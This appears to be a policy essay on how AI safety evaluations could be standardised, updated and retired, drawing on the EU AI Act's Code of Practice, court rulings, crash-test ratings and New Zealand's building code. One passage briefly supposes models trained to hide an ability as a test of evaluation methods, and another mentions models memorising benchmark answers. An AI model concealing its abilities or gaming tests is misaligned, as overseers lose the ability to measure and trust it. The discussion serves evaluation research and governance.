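Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even employee-like access isn't enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Social ties and understaffing are matters of degree, but under any voluntary arrangement the company can end the evaluator's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

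Embedded evaluators can find problems that a benchmark can't reveal, such as weak monitoring. But their results are hard to compare when each company grants different access. Companies also influence what evaluators examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

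Evaluators' access may be a good thing to codify first. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. A law could give evaluators a right to similar conditions without specifying any benchmarks.

A common assessment across companies is also practical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) later argued for assessing whole companies periodically rather than single models at release. Periodic assessments could cover internal-only models, which a test at release would miss.

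### A taskforce to write evaluation standards

Paskov and colleagues proposed that the EU set up a taskforce of vetted independent researchers to write standards for general-purpose model evaluations. It would update them about once a year, or sooner if experts raised an alert. Its other duties would include:

- keeping an up-to-date list of systemic risks, with examples of experiments that could reveal each one;
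- approving outside evaluators and periodically reviewing their fitness;
- auditing evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office;
- identifying evaluations for which standards would not improve safety.

The standards would aim for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code of Practice later adopted the first three. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can run it on their own computers without much extra engineering.

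Paskov and colleagues want developers to document their elicitation methods, the model's tools, and the calendar time and staff hours they spent on each evaluation. Developers would also give the taskforce versions without safeguards, a way to fine-tune the model, and access to related models. With this access, the taskforce could have checked how Llama 3 behaved without its safeguards.

The proposal has the same staffing problem that delayed the AI Act standards. Paskov and colleagues expect that matching industry salaries will be difficult, and warn that bureaucracy and the need for consensus could slow the work. Extra procedures might also discourage new evaluators and leave existing ones less time to invent methods. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is sparse, and their claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is an assumption.

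### Why an early draft can help even if it is wrong

People often don't discover that they disagree until someone puts a definition or procedure in writing. NIST's work on a testing standard revealed that people were using "red teaming" in conflicting ways. OpenAI and ARC Prize could argue about precise settings because ARC Prize had published an official set-up. If each company had kept its own set-up private, outsiders would have had little to criticise.

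A common method also produces data that researchers can use to judge it. Luechtefeld and colleagues could measure the reliability of the Draize eye test because laboratories had used it for decades. They couldn't have done this if every company had used its own test and changed it each year.

The Draize test also shows the limits of this argument, because it is still official more than 50 years after Weil and Scala exposed its faults. An early draft gives people something to improve, but someone must have the authority and a reason to improve it.

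### Whether a minimum becomes a maximum

Developers that now test more than a standard requires might cut back once meeting the standard gives them legal protection. Suppose five developers spend 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 weeks testing each new model, a total of 30 weeks. A new rule requires at least four. The developer that tests least adds two weeks, but the three that exceed the minimum could drop up to 12 weeks between them. The total falls if they drop more than two.

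With a six-week minimum, the two least careful developers add six weeks of testing in total and the two most careful can drop at most six, so total testing can't fall. A low minimum is therefore riskier than a demanding one. But total weeks are a crude measure, because if the developers that test most also build the most dangerous models, losing a week of their testing could matter more than gaining one elsewhere.

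The evidence on whether firms cut back is mixed. The National Research Council found no reward for vendors that exceeded the Orange Book, but most vendors GAO interviewed said Common Criteria evaluation had improved how they developed software. AI developers have other reasons to test, such as avoiding a public failure. The Code of Practice's requirement for open-ended testing also reduces the danger.

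### Whether a bad test gives false assurance

A poor common test can do harm if people relax when a model passes. Suppose an authority's own checks catch 50% of dangerous models. It adds a common test that catches 30%, then checks the models that pass less carefully and catches only 20% of the remaining dangerous ones. Together, the two steps catch

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%,

which is worse than before. If the authority had kept up its checks, the figure would have been 65%.

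Developer-chosen tests can give false assurance too, as METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring suggests. A public test at least lets independent researchers look for dangerous models it misses, provided that the developer or authority publishes the method and gives them enough access.

### Whether developers would dominate the drafting

Developers employ many of the people who understand these tests, and they can afford to send them to meetings. Paskov and colleagues mention regulatory capture as a risk but say little about how to prevent it. They suggest placing the taskforce in either the EU's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or its advisory forum, which also allows industry experts. The panel seems the better choice for deciding on the text, with developers giving evidence from outside.

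Companies already try to influence the rules. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had shared with Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

Without a common test, the developer writes the entire evaluation itself. A drafting committee lets critics take part and object to a specific text, provided they can afford to participate and can see the drafts. The European Ombudswoman's complaint about transparency in AI standards is therefore also relevant to the risk of industry capture.

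### When each approach works best

A simple example compares three options: no common test, a fixed test alone, and a fixed test as a minimum plus further tests that an outside evaluator chooses. Assume that a careful developer's own tests find 70% of dangerous faults and a careless developer's find 20%. The fixed test finds 40% when new, but only 5% once it has aged. The outside evaluator's tests find 60%, independently of what the fixed test finds. Assume also that developers stop their own testing once a common test exists, which is the worst case for codification.

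| Option | Careful developer, new test | Careless developer, new test | Careful developer, aged test | Careless developer, aged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common test | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Fixed test alone | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Fixed minimum plus evaluator's choice | 76% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Having no common test works best when developers are careful and the available tests are poor or about to become outdated. Today's tests of misalignment may fit that description, but outsiders can't easily tell which developers are careful. Embedded evaluators could help them find out.

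A fixed test alone works best for well-understood failures that change slowly, especially when there are many developers and few skilled evaluators. It is the cheapest way to compare models, and a regulator can use it to catch developers that would otherwise do almost nothing. In the example, a fixed test is better than no common test only for the careless developer and only while the test is new.

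The third option does best in the other three columns because the evaluator can keep looking for new faults after the fixed test has aged. It suits the most capable models, where unfamiliar failures could do the most damage. But it needs enough skilled evaluators with guaranteed access, and the Code of Practice already has an exception for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator. If the evaluator's tests found only 20% of faults, this option would find 52% with a new fixed test and 24% with an aged one, far below the careful developer's 70%.

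## Requirements that refer to results or to the state of the art

Drafters can name a result that the firm must achieve, or a level of quality that its methods must reach, instead of naming a test. Firms can then change their tests while the text stays the same. However, judging whether a firm has complied is harder than checking whether it ran a listed test.

### Three ways to word the same duty

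If a regulator wants developers to check whether a model could help criminals break into company networks, it could write the requirement in any of these ways.

| Form | Clause | What the authority has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive ("run test X") | "The provider shall run the model on the forty practice networks in Annex B for one hour each and report the share it breaches." | Whether the provider ran the test |
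| Outcome-based ("show that risk is below Y") | "The provider shall show that the model adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing over €1 billion of damage." | Whether the estimate is believable |
| State of the art | "The provider shall assess the model's hacking ability using methods that are at least state of the art." | Which methods now qualify |

Researchers then show that eight-hour runs reveal far more than one-hour runs. Under the prescriptive clause, a developer can keep using one-hour runs until the committee amends the annex. The outcome-based clause lets the developer use any test, including one-hour runs if they produce a convenient estimate and the authority doesn't object. Only the state-of-the-art clause requires the developer to switch, once the longer runs count as state of the art.

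### How the Code of Practice defines its terms

The EU's Code of Practice relies mainly on state-of-the-art wording. Its glossary, published by the European Commission, defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" methods must suit the purpose and may be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

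The difference matters because providers set the level of best practice themselves. If every provider uses one-hour runs and considers them good enough, one-hour runs are best practice. A university's eight-hour runs could still be state of the art, and the Code requires model evaluations to be state of the art.

Best practice is easier to establish because companies publish documents about their methods. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a July 2025 comparison of company documents with a draft of the Code, found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. But a company's description of its methods is weak evidence that the methods work.

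Signatories that rely on a particular method to comply must keep a record of why they chose it and show that record to the AI Office on request. A developer that kept using one-hour runs would therefore need a defensible reason. According to the Code's first recital, providers will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

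In another recital, the signatories agree that if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, this advances the state of the art and merits consideration for wider use. This is useful to a developer with a more efficient test, but the developer has to measure safety to show that the outcome is equal. Suppose the developer tries both tests on 20 models that researchers have trained to hide an ability. If the established test catches 12 and the new one catches 15, chance could easily explain the difference.

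### Who decides what is state of the art

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which methods are state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to update expectations. Their memo, published in April by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that a wide range of experts should establish the state of the art through scientific discussion, so providers' own practice is not enough to settle it.

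The memo proposes three criteria based on EU legal precedent. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by The Future Society, the think tank that co-wrote the memo, explains them in more detail. The last column applies them to the eight-hour runs.

| Criterion | Meaning | Eight-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Providers can feasibly adopt the method | Met if providers can get the practice networks, even if the public can't |
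| Proportionality | The method offers the best balance of effectiveness and burden, and high or uncertain risk justifies more burden | Probably met for a leading model, less clearly for a weak one |
| Verifiability | Outsiders can check the claims and reproduce test results | Met if a second laboratory gets similar results |

Proportionality would probably cause the most arguments, because a developer and a regulator can agree on what a test costs and what it finds but still disagree about whether it is worth the money.

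The memo also proposes a three-step procedure:

1. Monitoring identifies gaps in current methods, for example that one-hour runs underestimate new models.
2. Anyone, including companies, academics and civil society groups, can develop a better method and share the evidence with the AI Office.
3. The AI Office assesses the method against the criteria, with help from the EU's scientific panel where necessary, and announces any change in the state of the art.

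The Future Society also recommends secure channels for submitting evidence and a register of state-of-the-art measures. A register would help developers that can't follow all the research, but many firms would probably treat it as a list of approved tests, which would bring back some of the problems of a prescriptive rule. Still, the AI Office could change an entry without waiting for a standards committee to vote, so the register would go out of date more slowly than a standard if the Office had enough staff to maintain it.

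Some possible entries already exist, such as the July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its title describes it as "best practice", but government institutes wrote it, and under the Code's definitions it would become best practice only if providers accepted it. The AI Office could still treat it as evidence of the state of the art before then.

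### How courts have read similar clauses

Judges have dealt with this kind of wording for decades. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) began when a man who owned a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor sued to revoke the reactor's licence. German law allowed such a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for this type of reactor, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

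The Constitutional Court upheld the phrase "existing scientific knowledge" and compared it with two less demanding ones. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", an authority only has to find out what most practising technicians think, but their opinion lags behind new technology. "State of the art" avoids this lag because a method can qualify without general recognition, but authorities and courts then find it harder to establish the facts. Keeping up with "existing scientific knowledge" takes even more effort.

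The Code's "best practice" resembles the German phrase about recognised rules, except that it depends on the opinion of the companies the rule applies to. Its "state of the art" resembles the German phrase of the same name, although the Code's reference to research brings it closer to scientific knowledge.

The judges wrote that "Setting up rigid rules would be regression at the expense of safety". They accepted some legal uncertainty, at least where parliament would otherwise have to adopt impractical rules or none at all. They also recognised that vague wording leaves authorities and courts to supply the detail. For a reactor, the licensing authority supplied it before the plant could operate. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, and in some cases up to 15 business days later, so the model may already be on sale when the Office decides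 what the rule required.

The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) deals more directly with industry practice. EU law held producers liable for defective products but gave them a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale couldn't have revealed the defect. The United Kingdom's version depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The European Commission argued that this excused any firm that took its industry's standard precautions.

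The Court held that EU law refers to the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level", and not to an industry's safety practices or what a particular firm knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the firm put the product into circulation. The Court still dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would interpret their law differently.

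If a court read the Code in the same way, a developer couldn't defend one-hour runs by pointing out that all its rivals used them. The developer might have a defence if the only evidence for longer runs was in another company's confidential files. The 1997 judgment supports this reading but doesn't settle it, because it concerned a defence against claims for damage, whereas the Code covers how firms test before any damage occurs.

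### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with an outcome-based code that took effect in January 1993. Builders could still follow the old standards, now called "acceptable solutions", and the law treated their work as compliant. They could also propose an "alternative solution", but then the local council or a private certifier had to judge whether it met the code's sometimes very general requirements.

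Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains why the timber frames of many New Zealand houses rotted. Mediterranean-style houses, with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement, became popular from the mid-1990s. New Zealand is much wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drove rain into cracks and joints. Many of the houses had no cavity behind the skin to let the water out, and from 1995 their frames were often built from untreated timber.

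PricewaterhouseCoopers later estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repair and related costs, about NZ$270,000 per home.

A leaking house clearly broke New Zealand's building code, but councils had to predict from plans and inspections whether a house would leak, years before anyone could see the rot. Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, concludes that the councils misjudged these designs. Outcome-based rules depend more on experts than prescriptive ones do, and New Zealand had adopted an unusually pure form of them without making sure it had the right experts.

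The national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, doesn't seem to have noticed the problem early either. According to *The BIA and leaky buildings*, North Shore City Council claimed that the Authority approved its inspection processes in 1995 and severely criticised the same practices in 2003, after the crisis had emerged. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback from councils and unclear responsibility for identifying failures. With better feedback, the authorities might have stopped approving the designs sooner, without any change to the code.

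Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) note in *Weathertight buildings* that many people see the crisis as a canonical example of how not to implement outcome-based regulation. But Layton explains that the repair bill isn't the cost of changing the rules, because some houses might have leaked under the old ones. Converting the bill to 1991 prices alone cuts it to NZ$5.6 billion, and cheaper or more innovative building may have offset some of the rest. Layton even considers it possible that the change brought a net benefit. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when designs are approved without a way to verify the outcome than of whether prescriptive rules are cheaper overall.

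### Why AI developers can't yet prove that risk is low

An AI authority would face a harder version of the councils' problem. Councils eventually learn that a building has failed because its timber rots, but a model could pose a serious risk of catastrophe for years without causing one. A lack of incidents is therefore weak evidence that the authority was right to accept the developer's estimate.

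The outcome-based clause on cyberattacks shows how much would depend on judgement. Suppose ten criminal groups a year would attempt an attack of that size, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the model. Experts think the model would raise each group's chance to somewhere between 0.15% and 1%. The yearly risk that the model adds is then between

10 × (0.15% − 0.1%) = 0.5%

and

10 × (1% − 0.1%) = 9%.

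The limit is one percentage point, so the developer complies under the low estimate and far exceeds the limit under the high one. A trial could hardly settle which estimate is right, because researchers would need nearly 80,000 participants in each group to distinguish a 0.15% success rate from 0.1% with 80% power. The trial would also have to resemble a real attack.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that current risk management practices work in the real world. A review of 445 benchmarks, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, found that many relied on unclear definitions or weak analysis.

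The Code does contain an outcome-based requirement, because signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. But each signatory sets and justifies its own limit on acceptable risk, and may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate" instead of as a probability. It must also add a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. The evidence probably does not allow a more precise requirement, but under this one, two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally risky models and both follow the Code.

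These limits should also make the "conclusively ruled out" exception rare. A developer might use it for a model that plainly can't perform the first step of an attack, but not for one that merely scored below a threshold.

### Legal certainty and small firms

Even a provider that follows the Code has to interpret much of it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. A provider that misinterprets them could be fined, and fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025).

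Uncertainty costs small firms proportionally more. Suppose it takes €1 million a year to follow the research, justify each method and get legal advice. That is 0.2% of the budget of a firm that spends €500 million a year on its models, but 5% for one that spends €20 million. With a prescriptive rule, firms know what the law requires of them now, and Mumford notes that small and medium-sized firms particularly value this.

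For now, few small firms have to meet the Code's state-of-the-art requirements. Its drafters assumed the requirements would apply to only 5–15 providers at a time. Soder and Prović contrast this with about 33 models above the Act's computing threshold in July 2025, although one provider may have several models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites a count of around 25 and says compliance costs are a small fraction of the cost of the computing power used to train such models. But the Code's drafters warned that the same threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, some of which could come from much smaller companies.

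The Code lets small firms include less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations, but neither concession specifies which test to run.

The Code's security appendix handles this better by pairing each objective with a listed method. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters in storage or transit, and the listed method includes encryption with at least 256-bit security. The listed methods give small firms a clear default, but a signatory can use another method if it achieves the same objective.

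Pairing works well for encryption because specialists can compare two methods fairly reliably. For evaluations, the AI Office would often have to judge an alternative without knowing how well even the default measures risk, as New Zealand's councils had to judge new wall designs. The AI Office could still list a default test for small firms, such as the eight-hour runs, as long as it still required them to use something better once the default no longer counted as state of the art.

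## Scheduled revision, expiry and replacement of tests

A default test needs replacing when it goes out of date, and a rule can set in advance when it will be replaced and who will do it. Europe's car safety ratings do this with a published timetable. Other schemes use expiry dates, annexes that officials can amend, secret questions, or a score at which the test has to change. All of these schemes still need someone to write the new test in time.

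### Euro NCAP's timetable

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. The scheme is voluntary, so a carmaker can legally sell a car with no stars.

Euro NCAP (2025) describes its 2026 rules as the largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. It now scores cars out of 100 on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each area has its own minimum score for each star level, so good crash protection can't make up for poor crash avoidance.

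Carmakers knew the outline of the rules long before they took effect. The dates of the two drafts below come from *How Euro NCAP is changing the standard for vehicle safety*, a blog post by the vendor Xweather.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Roadmap announces the four new areas and a three-year cycle |
| Late 2024 | Version 0.9 of the new protocols |
| March 2025 | Version 1.0 |
| 2026 | The new protocols take effect |
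| 2029 | Next planned revision |

The final text came out only nine or ten months before it applied, but designers had known the direction of the changes for three years. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Euro NCAP was working on the 2029 changes while still explaining those for 2026.

The half-life formula used earlier for standards gives a rough estimate of how much usefulness a test keeps under this timetable. With a delay of 0.8 years and a three-year cycle, a test whose usefulness halves every five years keeps an average of 73% of its original usefulness, compared with 59% under the slow cycle. If usefulness halves every year, the average is only 24%. Three years is therefore a reasonable interval for crash tests, which probably age slowly, but too long for a fixed set of AI tasks.

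### What the ratings did to cars

When Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. Euro NCAP has raised its requirements many times since then, and old designs have lost stars as a result. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, and the same design earned none in 2017. A star rating is therefore hard to interpret without its year, and a buyer who compared a five-star car from 2005 with a four-star car from 2017 could easily pick the more dangerous one.

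Euro NCAP tended to include new safety features in its ratings before the law required them. It counted electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, from 2009, and the EU began requiring it in new models in 2011. Automatic emergency braking counted from 2014 and became compulsory for new models in 2022. The ratings probably sped up adoption, though carmakers could also see that legislation was coming.

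Ratings can also go further than a law already in force. The EU has required speed assistance in new types of car since 2022. *Euro NCAP* (2026), from the road safety group ETSC, reports that the new rating protocols also check on real roads whether the system identifies the correct speed limit. ETSC welcomes this because the system is only useful if its information is reliable.

There is fairly good evidence that Euro NCAP's star ratings tracked real injury risk. In 2010, Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with Swedish crash records. People in five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than people in two-star cars, and a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury. Their risk of death was 68% lower, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. But the comparison doesn't show how much the ratings improved safety, since carmakers might have improved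 their cars anyway, or whether the three-year cycle works better than a slower one would.

### Whether carmakers build to the test

The best evidence that carmakers design for the test comes from the United States. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did as well. Some carmakers had evidently strengthened the driver's side because it was the one being rated. The institute then added a passenger-side rating, which removed the incentive to protect only the driver.

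According to Xweather, European critics say that Euro NCAP's frontal tests effectively assess only how well a car protects its own occupants against a vehicle of similar size. A small car can score well and still do badly against a large one.

Carmakers earned Euro NCAP points for driver assistance systems that worked on a test track, but drivers complained about annoying warnings and sudden interventions. Drivers who switch a system off because it annoys them get no protection from it. Euro NCAP now also evaluates these systems in real-world driving and scores how smoothly they operate.

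Regular revision doesn't stop firms from building to the test, but it limits how long they can benefit from a particular gap in it. Revisions also have to respond to evidence from outside the test. If the American institute had only repeated its driver-side crashes, it would not have found the weakness on the passenger side.

### Expiry dates

ISO sets an expiry date for publicly available specifications, one of its lighter types of document. Within six years, ISO must convert the specification into another type of document or withdraw it. Under the ordinary five-year review, a committee can confirm the old text without changing it. An expiry date shifts the work to the people who want to keep the test.

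An expiry date is easy to write into a rule, but someone later has to produce a replacement test. If nobody has done so by the time the test expires, legislators will face strong pressure to extend the date. The EU was in a similar position when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations because the standards were late.

Deadlines for retiring a test are more likely to be met when replacements are ready, as they were when the OECD deleted its old LD50 guideline. The US government also kept to its 2026 date for retiring FIPS 140-2 certificates, although buyers then had a limited choice of newer products.

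European law has an advantage here because the duty in the AI Act would remain if a harmonised standard lost its legal effect on a fixed date. Developers could still justify another method of meeting that duty, though they would lose convenience and some legal certainty. Drafters could make extensions harder by limiting each one to, say, six months and requiring the authority to publish evidence that the old test still works.

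### Annexes that officials can amend

A law can put technical details in an annex that an authority can change without reopening the rest of the law. The 2026 amendments to the European Union's AI Act do this with Annex XIV, which lists types of AI system. Authorities use the list when they notify the Commission of approved assessment bodies. The Commission can add, remove or move entries by delegated act in light of technical progress or new scientific evidence. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act within a set period, normally three months.

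Annex XIV contains no test methods, but an annex under the same arrangement could list default tests or the settings for running them. Amending it might take months, whereas the full legislative process usually takes years. An amendment would also attract less attention, so a well-prepared company could influence an annex more easily than an article of a law. Publishing the draft and the reasons for each change would reduce that risk.

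A more likely failure is that nobody uses the power. The European Commission can also change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The chairs who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that this threshold might soon be too low, but a year later the Commission's page on the Code still gave the same figure, 10^25 operations.

### Hidden and rotating questions

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American schoolchildren, publishes some of its questions after each round and replaces them. It keeps others secret and reuses them to link the results of one round to the next. A separate long-term version has kept much the same content since the 1970s so researchers can follow trends over decades.

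The same method would make it harder to train a model on an AI benchmark. Suppose a testing body has 100 secret tasks and replaces 25 every three months. Each task is in use for a year, and any two successive editions share 75 tasks, which the testers can use to put both on the same scale. But every link adds some error. If the random error in each link has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error between editions a year apart is

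√4 × 1 = 2 points,

and after four years it is 4 points. A difference of 3 points between this year's model and one from four years ago would then mean very little.

Schools can use a fixed long-term test because children's abilities change slowly. A fixed AI test would saturate, perhaps within a year or two, and could no longer link scores across versions. The testing body would have to keep adding harder tasks to the shared set before the easier ones stopped being useful, and keep access to a few old models to run on the new tasks.

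Secrecy also hides broken tasks from outsiders, so the standards body could publish each task when retiring it. Researchers could then at least check past results.

### A paid body that maintains tests

Rotating tests works only if someone is paid to write new ones. Euro NCAP and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety have permanent staff for this, and the taskforce proposed by Paskov and colleagues would give the EU a similar body for general-purpose AI models. Standards committees depend largely on experts lent by their employers.

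The work could be expensive. Suppose the body needs 30 new tasks that take an expert a week, and pays three experts to attempt each one at €100 an hour. Measuring human times alone would cost

30 × 3 × 40 × €100 = €360,000.

At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons quadruple in a little over seven months. Tasks of the same relative difficulty would then take four weeks each, and the next round would cost €1.44 million. The body would soon have to rely on estimated times or find another scale.

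A permanent body can also become attached to its own tests, or avoid upsetting whoever funds it. Car insurers have good reason to fund tough crash tests because they pay for injuries. AI testing has no equally obvious sponsor. Public money or a compulsory levy on developers would be safer than fees that a developer can stop paying after a bad result.

The Code's chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for enforcing the AI Act as a whole. In their statement, published with the European Commission's safety chapter, they also asked for a foresight unit, because it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but set no figure and keep the usual budget process. The AI Office now does some monitoring. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it presented a review of new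 capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to its advisory forum in November.

### Retirement at a set score

By the late 2010s, so many fridges and washing machines had reached the top classes of the EU's energy labels for household appliances that the EU had added A+, A++ and A+++. It returned to a plain A-to-G scale for several products in 2021. A 2017 regulation now requires the Commission to review a label when it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B, and expects further progress. A new scale should start with class A empty, and most models should not reach that class for at least ten years.

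A similar rule for AI might retire a set of tasks once any model solves 80% of them. Unlike a fixed date, this rule would adjust to the pace of progress, but it would have to specify the set-up. GPT-6 Astra would have triggered it on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with the adapted set-up. With the standard set-up, even its successor would not have triggered it by November.

Broken tasks can also stop the trigger from working. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests, a model that has not memorised the expected answers may never score above 70%, and the benchmark would stay in force after it had stopped separating the best models. A model that had memorised them could pass 80% and retire the benchmark without having the ability it was meant to measure. Developers might also withhold their best scores to keep an easy test in use. An independent body should therefore run the models itself,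 check the failed tasks before deciding whether to retire a benchmark, and have a replacement nearly finished when scores reach, for example, 60%.

### How the EU plans to update the Code of Practice

The chairs recommended regularly reviewing and updating the safety chapter, for example every two years, so that developers could plan for the updates. Emergency updates that took effect immediately would be possible only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Between updates, the AI Office would give guidance on how to comply in light of new developments.

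The European Commission has adopted parts of this.

| Recommendation | What the Commission or the law now provides |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews and updates | A review at least every two years; updates are optional |
| Emergency updates with immediate effect | No such mechanism; the AI Office may propose a streamlined process |
| Continuous guidance | The AI Office may issue guidance |

Summaries sometimes confuse reviews with updates. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says updates are expected at least every two years, but the European Commission promises only reviews. The first review is due by mid-2027 and could leave the code unchanged. No revised version seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

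Signatories also have to agree to any new text. The Commission will invite them to sign it, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. If an update required eight-hour runs instead of one-hour runs, a developer could refuse it, but would then have to show compliance in some other way and could expect more requests for information. An emergency update with immediate effect would be hard to reconcile with the need for agreement, because a voluntary signatory can't easily be bound by a text it hasn't seen.

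The Commission does have some leverage. The AI Act requires it to monitor codes regularly and publish its assessment of whether they are adequate. If the Commission decided the old text no longer met the Act's requirements, developers would presumably gain little from continuing to follow it.

Guidance is quicker, and the European Commission has begun to publish interpretive work. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and adds priorities and a checklist. Producing it did not require renegotiating the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reports differ. Further interpretive work could address this problem,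 but developers can ignore advice more easily than a revised commitment.

### Withdrawing a standard's legal effect

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) provides a way to undo the citation:

1. A member state or the European Parliament tells the Commission that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements, and explains why.
2. The Commission consults a committee of member states or experts in the sector.
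3. It keeps the citation, keeps it with a restriction, or withdraws it.
4. It publishes the decision and, if necessary, asks the standards body for a revision.

A restriction would often be the best choice for an outdated test. The Commission could exclude the clause that contains the one-hour limit and leave the rest of the standard in force. The objector would have to show that the standard does not meet the law, not just that a better test exists. This should be easier for general-purpose models, because the AI Act itself requires protocols that reflect the state of the art.

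The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls the objection system "too long, cumbersome and inefficient" and reports that most of the harmonised standards then cited were more than five years old. Many of those standards may still work well, but their age suggests that nobody uses withdrawal to keep standards current.

The European Commission can also write common specifications itself, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. *Article 41* sets the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate standard. There must also be no cited standard that covers the same requirements, and none expected within a reasonable time.

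These conditions make common specifications more useful for filling in for missing standards than for replacing old ones. If a cited standard contained an outdated test, the Commission would probably have to withdraw the citation before it could issue a common specification instead. It can't yet issue one for general-purpose models, because it hasn't requested a standard for them. And if a harmonised standard is cited later, the Commission must repeal the matching specification, even if the specification's test was better.

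In October 2026 the Commission proposed a standardisation law that aims to cut the average time for a requested standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify common specifications, let more organisations contribute, and allow firms to use interim documents to help show conformity. Of these changes, interim documents could help most with AI tests, since four years is still far longer than most benchmarks stay useful.

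Faster drafting could favour companies that can send experts at short notice. In their December *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two other small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation of small firms. The Commission's evaluation had found that small firms and civil society often lack the resources to take part effectively.

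### Matching the device to the part of the evaluation

The parts of an AI evaluation become outdated at very different speeds, so a single revision date would be too late for some and needlessly disruptive for others.

| Part of the evaluation | Suitable device | Who acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sets | Secret, rotating tasks, with retirement at a set score | A paid testing body | Scores from different years become hard to compare |
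| Harmful requests | New requests for each test | The testing body | New sets may be easier or harder than old ones |
| Elicitation settings | Frequent guidance, or an annex that officials can amend | The AI Office or the Commission | Officials fall behind or rely too much on developers |
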